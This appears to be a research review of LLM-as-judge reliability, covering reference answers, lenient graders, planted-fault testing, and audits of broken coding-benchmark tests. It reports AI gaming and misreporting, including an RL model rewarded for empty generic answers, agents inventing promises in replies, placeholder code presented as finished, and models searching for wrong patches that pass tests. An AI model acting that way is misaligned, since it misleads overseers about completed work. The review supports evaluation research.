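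In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a judge depends on its own ability to answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and experts with access to the correct answers judged whether the 1,200 responses were correct, not which ones they preferred. The team dropped the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

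Each judge graded the responses with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, or with an expert's answer. These kappas measure how well three of the five judges agreed with the experts' labels, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.

| Judge | Its own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
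| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Questions that a judge can't answer may also have a different mix of right and wrong responses, which affects kappa. Comparing the columns within a row avoids this problem because the responses are the same. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, giving it an expert's answer raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81, so it could compare a response with a correct answer even when it couldn't produce one.

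A judge needs a correct reference answer, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.69 when given expert references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's verified answers. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references deliberately altered to be wrong. Faulty references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

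Wrong references mostly made judges too strict, because correct responses no longer matched the reference. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models. When the judges received false solutions to mathematical physics problems, their average marking error rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks, and some correct answers got almost no marks.

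Judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answer in the reference with a wrong person, place or thing, and found that judges often disregarded it when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. A judge may be more likely to overrule a short answer that contradicts its training than a worked solution it would have to check, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

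### Inability can also make a judge too strict

When judges have no reference answer, they often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the one they are grading. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) made this step explicit by having the judge answer first. The judge then caught many more wrong answers when its own answer was right, but its grading got worse when its own answer was wrong.

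Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found similar behaviour on a larger scale. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 maths, knowledge and reasoning problems and grade one another's responses. On harder problems, judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they rejected did not consistently rise or fall. In 39.1% of the cases where a judge rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, it had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge that can't solve a problem can therefore reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones.

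A judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, especially when they had no correct reference answer.

Judging can still be easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers very difficult maths problems, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. This is encouraging, but a judge can match or beat the solver on this comparison without being able to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. A judge that accepted every step would be right exactly as often as the solver, and a judge that rejected every step would be right more often than the solver if most of the steps were wrong.

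### Answers without content

Some graders reward the form of an answer even when it has no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that collapsed because the model learned to produce a few generic opening words and no solution. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding these responses. Other strong LLM judges also accepted nearly empty answers.

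Accepting an empty answer is different from believing a false claim, because an empty answer claims nothing. It is also different from being unable to solve the problem, since anyone can see that the answer contains no solution. The model in training found this weakness by trying responses and repeating whatever earned a reward. A benchmark of ordinary attempts might never include such an answer. Retraining the graders on data that included empty answers made them much more robust, so this weakness seems easier to fix than the others, at least for the kinds of empty answer developers already know about.

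### What a stronger model can change

Stronger models appear less likely to accept unverified claims. GPT-6.1-Sol approved none of the requests that Yao and colleagues tested, but it had helped select the cases, which may have favoured it. Reasoning before answering helped some models but not all. When the claim was the only note, reasoning cut DeepSeek's wrong approvals from 39.2% to zero but raised Seed's from 36.2% to 46.7%. When requests carried a forged approval from a supervisor, reasoning raised Seed's approval rate from 3.6% to 42.1%.

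The judges in Advani's experiment date from 2024 and 2025, so 0.65 isn't an upper limit for current models. Sonnet 4.5, the newest of them, performed best under every condition. To find out how much has changed, researchers would need to run current judges on the same τ²-Bench sample and give them the company's rules.

A stronger model can also solve more of the problems it has to grade. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges' accuracy rose steadily with their problem-solving ability on medium-difficulty problems, but levelled off at a balanced accuracy of around 65% on hard maths problems. The strongest models they tested are now well behind the best, and many of those problems would no longer be hard for current models.

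But the models under review are improving too, and their mistakes are becoming harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B grade maths solutions by different models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak models tended to contain contradictions or obvious slips, while those from strong models were consistent arguments built on an early mistake. Qwen2.5-72B may also have missed some of Qwen3-32B's errors because it is prone to the same ones, but the pattern appeared with nearly all the judges. A developer who tests a judge on last year's agent may therefore underestimate how much wrong work it will accept from this year's.

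A better model may infer more from a screenshot, or detect that a claim has no support and decline to give a verdict, but greater ability cannot recover evidence that the judge never receives.

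## How lenient judges are caught

To find out how lenient a judge is, a developer has to test it on work already known to be wrong. Ordinary use rarely reveals leniency, because nobody rechecks most of the work a judge accepts. A sound test has five steps.

1. Collect outputs that are wrong but plausible. These can be natural failures, such as patches that failed hidden tests, or correct work with a planted fault.
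2. Match each wrong output with a correct one that is as similar as possible.
3. Hide the labels, shuffle the outputs and remove other clues, such as differences in length or formatting.
4. Report the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones that it rejects, each with a confidence interval.
5. Read the cases where the judge and the label disagree, since either could be wrong.

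The flawed shop patch and the reference solution make a good matched pair. A judge that rejects the flawed patch may have found the bug, but if it also rejects the reference solution, it probably rejected the patch for another reason.

### Choosing the wrong outputs and their matches

Natural failures contain agents' real mistakes, but they can be scarce. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks, a developer needs about 2,000 labelled runs to collect 100 failures. Developers can instead plant as many faults as the test needs, but planted faults may be too easy to spot.

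In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for planted faults that judges would miss. They rewrote some of the rules given to a simulated customer-service agent so that following the rewritten rules meant breaking the real ones. They kept a rewritten rule only if one LLM judge confirmed that the agent's behaviour had changed and another missed the violation. In the healthcare conversations, GPT-5 flagged 77.7% of the turns that broke a rule. It was right about 92.9% of the compliant turns, where it had to name the rule that applied as well as find no violation. The figures for GPT-4o-mini were 15.4% and 51.1%. Because the team selected faults that a judge had already missed, the detection rates probably understate how many ordinary violations the models would catch.

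The correct outputs need as much care as the wrong ones. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They matched each wrong answer with three correct ones:

- an answer citing the newer standard
- an answer citing the old standard, for a question about a date before the replacement existed
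- an answer citing a different old standard, which a newer document had amended but not replaced

In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, regardless of the date in the question. If it had been tested only on wrong answers, it would have looked excellent. Shah and colleagues also counted a fault as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, so a vague complaint about content did not count.

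Their other safeguard was to compare the judges with a simple lookup that used no language model. When the judges received an accurate record of replacements, they caught nearly every fault, but so did the lookup, so the useful test was a record that left a replacement out. In that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 faults when it had only the texts of the two standards, but 1 of 24 when it also had the faulty record.

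### The trajectory-judge study

Mohammadi took matching further by testing judges on faulty runs and the runs he had made them from. His scripted customer-service agent must identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It then has to refund the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and reply without claiming anything it hasn't established. The simulated payment system issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility.

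He planted each of six faults in 50 runs and added 100 clean runs. Two of the judges used Qwen2.5 14B. One saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and had to decide whether the reply resolved the request. The other saw the whole trajectory and had to check each step against the procedure. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also saw the whole trajectory and had to check each step.

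Mohammadi counts a detected fault as a "positive", so his recall is the true negative rate as defined here, and his false-alarm rate is one minus the true positive rate.

| Judge | Faulty runs rejected (true negative rate) | Clean runs accepted (true positive rate) | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14B model | 61% | 67% | 0.16 |
| Every step, 14B model | 86% | 100% | 0.83 |
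| Every step, 8B model | 99% | 0% | −0.01 |

The smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. It would have ranked first on a test made up only of faulty runs. Its F1 score for finding faults was still 0.85, because three-quarters of the runs were faulty.

The last column corrects for this. Paired discrimination is

share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

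The measure is Youden's J calculated on matched runs. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that treats each faulty run the same as its original scores 0.

The matching makes a large difference. For the reply-only judge, the rates in the table give an ordinary J of 0.67 + 0.61 − 1 = 0.28, but its paired discrimination was only 0.16. This judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, and none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly refused one because the return was too late, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Two of the fault types could occur only where a refund was due, so the faulty set contained more of the cases that the judge flagged anyway. (The paired figures cover 251 faults, because the originals of the other 49 weren't among the 100 clean runs.)

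The results for each fault show what the two 14B judges could detect.

| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: paired | Every step: flagged | Every step: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
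| Refunds more than the authorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

Four of the faults don't change the reply, so the judge that saw only the reply could not detect them, yet it flagged up to 76% of them. When Mohammadi repeated the test in October with the same model on newer software, the judge flagged only 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both tests.

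Grouping the faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the runs that ended with the wrong refund or a missed handover, and 45% of the other faulty runs. But the paired figures were 0.39 and 0.05, and both came entirely from the two faults that change the reply. Mohammadi therefore recommends also reporting results by whether the fault changes what the judge reads.

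The two 14B judges had different instructions as well as different evidence, so he tested the combinations. On the four faults that don't change the reply, a judge that saw every step had a paired discrimination of 0.69 when asked only about the reply and 1.00 when told to check each step. Seeing the steps was essential, and the instruction to check them helped the judge use that evidence.

Neither judge was good at catching invented promises. One planted sentence was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. In one such case, the step-checking judge checked all six steps and approved the run with a confidence of 0.92. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without helping, because for 32 of the 42 promises it missed, none of the three verdicts had flagged the run.

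This is strong evidence that the share of faults flagged can be misleading, because the labels are exact and the comparison is simple. The detection rates are much less general because they come from artificial faults in one simulated help desk and from two small models released in 2024.

In the October tests, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops. But when a real model drove the agent, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 episodes that the automatic checks had marked as early stops. The planted stops always ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", an obvious sign of unfinished work. The seven episodes that the judge missed ended with replies that sounded like a resolution. The same model was both agent and judge in those episodes, which may have made the judge more likely to accept the mistakes.

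### How many cases a test needs

The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its true error rate could still be above zero. If a judge wrongly flags a share p of clean runs, the chance that it flags none of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the p that makes this chance 2.5%, so

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 100 runs, the limit p is 3.62%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 370 clean runs without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,700.

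That uncertainty matters when faults are rare. Mohammadi worked out what would happen if 5% of runs were faulty, and his rates give these results for 10,000 runs.

| | Every step, if it rejects no correct runs | Every step, if it rejects 3.62% of correct runs | Reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs rejected, out of 500 | 428 | 428 | 307 |
| Correct runs rejected, out of 9,500 | 0 | 344 | 3,135 |
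| Share of rejected runs that are faulty | 100% | 55% | 9% |
| Share of accepted runs that are correct (precision) | 99.2% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

The first two columns are both consistent with the test. In one, every rejection is justified, while in the other, a person reviewing the rejected runs spends almost half the time on good work. Papers about finding faults usually call the third row precision. The precision in the last row barely changes because 95% of the runs are correct before any judging, so it doesn't reliably reveal a lenient judge when faults are rare.

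The same formula applies to wrong outputs, which matter most in a test for leniency. If a judge rejects all 20 wrong patches in a test, its false positive rate could still be as high as 17%. Adding thousands of correct patches to the test would not reduce that uncertainty.

Near-copies of a mistake don't add much information either. The 50 invented promises in the trajectory-judge study used only four different sentences. The step-checking judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts combined. Its 18% detection rate therefore depends mainly on how often the voucher sentence appeared. A developer learns more from 50 different mistakes than from 50 copies of four mistakes, even though the usual formula gives both the same confidence interval.

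### Degraded and fabricated runs

Many developers don't have a simulator in which they can replay a run. They can still take a good output, damage it and ask whether the judge prefers the original. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, provides software that does this for text and for agent trajectories. It can damage a trajectory in nine ways:

- change the value of an argument in a tool call
- remove a required argument
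- add a meaningless argument
- replace one tool with another
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- remove a step
- alter the result that a tool returned
- cut the run off halfway
- add redundant steps

The last change makes the run longer and worse, so it exposes a judge that favors longer runs. The software shows the judge every pair in both orders to check whether position affects the verdict.

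KC reports results only for text, so there is no evidence yet on how judges handle the damaged trajectories. In the text test, a compressed 7B version of Qwen2.5 preferred the original response 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. Reversing the order of the responses left its verdict unchanged on only 48% of the Swahili pairs. Each language had ten original responses, which is too few for a precise comparison.

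Simple edits meant to damage an output also need checking, because removing a step or a closing sentence doesn't always make it worse. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), two annotators confirmed that each damaged run or report contained the intended fault, that the original didn't, and that the edit hadn't introduced another major fault. The benchmark has 472 pairs of original and damaged outputs from research agents, which search for evidence and write long reports. The best of 14 judges scored the original higher in 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning fault, 54.5% with a tool-use fault and 47.5% with a fault in the report.

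Two of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, but a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs, which suggests that it gave both runs the same score almost every time. The results show that judges often don't lower the score for a small fault. Some may have noticed the fault and considered it too minor to matter.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVidBench*, went beyond damaging real runs and wrote fake ones. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.7, scores how well an agent gathered the evidence to answer a question about a video. The judge has a list of the evidence a good run should contain, but never sees the answer key. For each of 50 questions, the team wrote a run that confidently stated the correct answer and gave generic reasons, with no tool calls or observations. These runs averaged 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, while real runs on the same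 questions averaged 0.758, and the two ranges didn't overlap.

This is good evidence that the judge doesn't reward a confident correct answer on its own. But a run with no evidence is easy to recognise, especially with a list of what to look for. In a harder test, the team took a real run and deleted everything that supported one item on the list, including later mentions of it. The average score fell by 0.41, and the judge lowered its rating for the missing item in 73% of cases. In the other 27%, it apparently still gave full credit for the deleted evidence.

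An and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't reliably recognise a fake run whose author knew the answer and supplied all the evidence. They argue that this couldn't happen in their benchmark, because the agents don't have the answers and every observation comes from a real tool call. Developers whose agents write their own logs wouldn't have that protection.

### Reading the disagreements

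Error rates measure how often a judge is wrong, but a developer usually has to read the cases to find out why. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues used a model to sort the judges' mistakes on computer-use runs, and people rechecked its work. Accepting an incomplete task as complete accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was the most common mistake for every judge. The team suggests telling judges to verify completion explicitly, but hasn't tested this.

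Reading the judge's comments can also show that the fault lies outside the judge. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe an agent their company built to take food and drink orders. The automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 separate defects in them. The gate also passed all 220 conversations in a larger set, although the LLM judge had written notes about possible bugs in 125 of them. A keyword search suggested that 114 of these notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation.

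The scoring form had no category for such faults, so the judge recorded 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". A stricter judge would have made no difference, because the gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. But the notes don't show how accurate the judge was, because Zhang and colleagues didn't match them with the confirmed defects.

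When a judge accepts work that failed its tests, the tests may be wrong. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* describes how the company investigated such cases with a judge it sells. The judge scores patches from 0 to 1 against a weighted checklist, without running any code. Faros AI tested it on about 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and found 152 patches that failed the tests but scored above the average for patches that passed.

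An LLM then classified each case separately. It had the patch, the official fix, the task, the test results, the completed checklist and the official fix's score on the same checklist. If the official fix scored poorly, the company blamed the checklist.

| Classification | Share of the 152 patches |
|---|---|
| Mostly right, but failed on a detail such as a broken import | 47% |
| Worked, but used a different design from the official fix | 23% |
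| Mechanical faults, such as broken imports or junk files | 12% |
| Incomplete, with placeholder code presented as finished | 9% |
| Made the requested change but broke something else | 7% |
| Faulty checklist | 1% |

Faros AI concludes that about three-quarters of the disagreements show the score working as intended, and that about a fifth are the judge's mistakes. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure progress, since a nearly finished patch is more useful than an empty one. But if the score is used to decide whether to accept a patch, the near misses are wrong acceptances too. Near misses, mechanical faults, incomplete patches and patches that broke something else together make up 75% of the cases. The line between near misses and mechanical faults is uncertain, because broken imports appear in both.

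Scoring the official fix is a useful control, but it tests only whether the checklist gives correct work a high score. A checklist that gave every patch a high score would pass. To test for leniency, Faros AI would need to score patches with known faults on the same checklists. The company also read only the failed patches that scored well, so its review can't show how often the judge gave low scores to patches that passed.

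The 23% with a different design are the most likely to reflect errors in the tests, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that overly strict tests were common. But an LLM's opinion that a patch works is the kind of evidence the tests were supposed to replace. A developer could settle these cases by writing new tests from the task description, confirming that the official fix passes them, and running them on the disputed patches. People who relabel such cases should choose their labels before reading the judge's reasons. Rosset and colleagues' annotators did not do this in their second round.

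## When the tests themselves are wrong

The error rates in the earlier sections mostly rest on the assumption that the label is correct. But people write the hidden tests, often for another purpose, and the tests can be wrong in two ways. Some are too strict and reject correct work. If the shop's tests called a helper function that the developers happened to add and the bug report never mentions, every patch without that helper would fail, even if it fixed the bug. Other tests are too loose and accept wrong work. If nobody had thought to test cancelled orders, a patch that mishandled them could still pass.

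Overly strict tests can make a judge look more lenient than it is, because when the judge accepts a correct patch that the tests failed, the researcher counts a false positive. Loose tests can make it look too harsh, since rejecting a wrong patch that passed them counts as a false negative.

### How wrong labels change a judge's score

Suppose that half of 1,000 patches are correct, and that the tests reject 10% of the correct patches and accept 20% of the wrong ones.

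| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Tests fail | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A perfect judge accepts the 500 correct patches and rejects the rest. It accepts 50 of the 450 patches that fail the tests, so a researcher who trusts the tests would measure a false positive rate of 11%. It also rejects 100 of the 550 patches that pass, which the researcher would measure as a false negative rate of 18%.

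The next table compares it with two worse judges. Both accept 20% of the wrong patches and reject 10% of the correct ones, but one makes its mistakes on the same patches as the tests, while the other's mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes.

| Judge | Measured false positive rate | Measured share of good patches rejected | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 11% | 18% | 85% | 100% |
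| Same mistakes as the tests | 0% | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Unrelated mistakes | 28% | 23% | 75% | 85% |

The judge that shares the tests' blind spots beats the perfect one by 15 points.

If a judge's mistakes are unrelated to the tests' mistakes, the distortion follows a simple rule:

measured J = true J × (share of passing patches that are correct − share of failing patches that are correct).

Here the bracket is 450/550 − 50/450, or about 0.71. Youden's J falls by the same 29% for every such judge, so the researcher still ranks the judges correctly. The ranking becomes unreliable when some of them share the tests' mistakes.

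A reward model or judge can easily reproduce the tests' mistakes. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM on test results, so it may have learned to accept the kinds of incomplete work that tests tend to miss. Ugare and Chandra's exploring judge could read the tests and had to predict their outcome. This is a sensible goal for a judge meant to replace the tests, but a high score then means that the judge predicts the test results well, including the wrong ones.

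The distortion also depends on how good the agents are. With the same tests, a perfect judge would get these results.

| Share of patches that are correct | Measured false positive rate | Measured share of good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% | 2% |

When 90% of the patches are correct, most of the failures are correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected. Strict tests therefore do more damage as agents improve, and a researcher could easily mistake a good judge for a very lenient one.

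### OpenAI's audits

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one task is to make the code-checking tool Pylint read type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One such task describes a single issue in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests cover all three issues that the original fix resolved.

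OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate of the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark. If every other task were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500. The selection also favours strict tests over loose ones, because a task with loose tests is easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from Django's release notes. A judge that has memorized the official fix may likewise reject a correct patch because it lacks the parameter, and its verdict will be counted as right because the patch also fails the tests.

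OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks. In July it published an audit of that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers assessed each task and identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. The engineers formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis, which makes their labels more independent.

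Most of the faults fell into four groups.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce implementation details that the instructions don't specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Work that follows the instructions fails |
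| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both could have missed faults there.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

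### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

A repaired version followed in October. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Most of the defects probably made the tests too strict.

| Effect of the defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work could fail | 357 | 46 |
| The task was too easy, or incomplete work could pass | 19 | 37 |
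| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 overstates how many tasks were badly broken. For 223 of them, the team changed only the files that control grading, for example to stop a task from running the entire project's tests. Many of those tasks may have graded most patches correctly before the change.

LLM audits flagged 200 tasks as possibly faulty, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. They found the complaints about 45 of the tasks unfounded. Where the instructions omitted something that the tests required, the engineers added it. For example, one task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. Its tests require the name "Sample" for an application stored as "Sample.app", but the old instructions didn't say to remove ".app". A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution, then tried to solve the task from the new text. The team kept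 the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

This is strong evidence that the repaired instructions are sufficient, and the scores support it. The team repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. Every configuration tested on the old version had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the new benchmark, so strict tests can be rejecting very few of its correct solutions.

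A high pass rate can't show that the tests catch bad work, though. The engineers discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests, rather than write new tests for the features the old ones missed, and repaired the other by adding a single check. Researchers have to examine the patches that pass to find the wrong ones among them.

### TestJack and the runs that passed

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, audit successful runs by writing new tests for them. (They are a different team from the one that studied customers' unverified claims.) A new test counts against a submission only if it meets three conditions:

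1. it checks something that the task requires
2. the reference solution passes it
3. the submission fails it

A test with one cancelled order meets all three conditions for the flawed shop patch. Without the first, the auditor could fault a patch for any harmless difference from the reference solution. Without the second, a model that misread the task could write a wrong test and count the patch as wrong for failing it.

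In the audit, an agent running GPT-5.5 breaks the task into separate requirements, checks which ones the official tests cover, and looks for faults in the submitted patch. It writes a test for each suspected fault and runs it on both the patch and the reference solution. A second agent then uses the task description to decide whether the task really requires what the test checks. It doesn't infer requirements from the reference solution.

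One task in SWE-Bench Pro is to make the music server Navidrome store the paths of each album's images in its database. The official test checks only that the program finds the image files when it scans a folder. GPT-5.6-Sol's patch passed this test because it finds the files, but it never creates the database column to store their paths. TestJack's new test checks for the column, and the reference solution passes it while the patch fails.

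Yao, Wang and colleagues audited 4,487 passing runs and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

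DeepSWE supplied most of the runs, and without it the refuted share falls to 18.6%. DeepSWE's high rate is still surprising, because its developers wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from real projects.

If these results are right, a perfect judge checked against the official tests would appear to reject 29% of good patches on SWE-Bench Pro and 8% on SWE-bench Verified.

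Running the code shows whether the second and third conditions hold, but a model has to judge the first. That judgment is easy when the task states the requirement. Many requirements are only implied, and for those TestJack checks what other models did. If more than half of the models with passing runs mostly skip an unstated requirement, TestJack attributes the failure to the task description and doesn't count it against the submission.

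In one DeepSWE task, the agent had to add a flag showing whether a log window is following its newest entries. The task description doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. All 30 audited runs chose one reasonable meaning and the reference solution used the other, so TestJack blamed the description. It found such ambiguities in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. But this rule can also blame the description for a model's fault. Yao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because their training gave them no credit for behaviour that tests don't check.

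A smaller version of the audit examines only a few runs of each task, then tries the resulting tests on all the others. On the same set of runs from three of the benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 and the full audit refuted 1,265. The published rates imply that both refuted about 916 runs, or 41% of the runs that either one refuted. Yao, Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. The disagreement suggests that 34.4% is a rough estimate, even though a test that anyone can rerun supports each refutation.

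The lower success rates in the table aren't fully corrected either. TestJack assumes that the official tests require nothing beyond the task description, but OpenAI's audit showed that this is often false for SWE-Bench Pro. TestJack checks only passing runs, so it can lower a success rate but never raise it.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asks how many tasks have tests that would accept a wrong patch if a model searched for one. This matters in reinforcement learning because an agent gets many attempts at each task.

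Rajan had Claude models search for such patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. He then ran each passing patch and the reference solution on the same inputs, and counted a task if any passing patch behaved differently from the reference. In a stricter count, the difference had to appear on a case that the bug report describes.

| Model that searched | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affects a case in the report |
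|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference solution | 32.0% | 10.2% |

In the first two rows, the model saw part of the reference solution, which an agent in training would not see. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three searches. The same tests look much worse when a stronger model searches, so any such rate depends on both the tests and the model. The tasks come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 projects, and some of the patches with different behaviour may be valid alternatives.

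Comparing behaviour with the reference solution removed some mistakes. An earlier version of Rajan's paper reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the 14 tasks it counted, the patches labelled wrong were the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 had no access to the reference solution, 31% of its passing patches matched that solution.

Rajan measured how often wrong patches pass in practice, using runs that had passed their tests and gone into the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Among 873 runs whose patches weren't copies of the reference solution, 19.4% produced a patch that behaved differently from that solution on a case described in the task. A model reviewing these differences judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and two model reviews together gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. A reward model trained on the same labels would learn to score such patches highly.

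Wrong patches can also pass the tests in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Sonnet 5.5 found such patches on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. For each one, Rajan's system wrote a new test that the reference solution passes and the wrong patch fails. On another 35 tasks, the system couldn't determine whether a passing patch was correct. The repair seems to have worked well on tests that reject correct patches, but it left many that accept wrong ones.

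Rajan examined 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, compared with 43.5% in TestJack. The two audits used different models and benchmark versions, and Rajan covered only the 103 tasks not already fixed or excluded. But 542 of his patches, or 40%, behaved differently from the reference solution on something the task states. Two models both considered 47 of these patches wrong, and a stricter model review of those 47 confirmed 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the audits decide which differences matter, and both leave that decision to models. Rajan describes his figure as a lower bound. People would need to review a sample of the disputed patches to find out which audit is more accurate.

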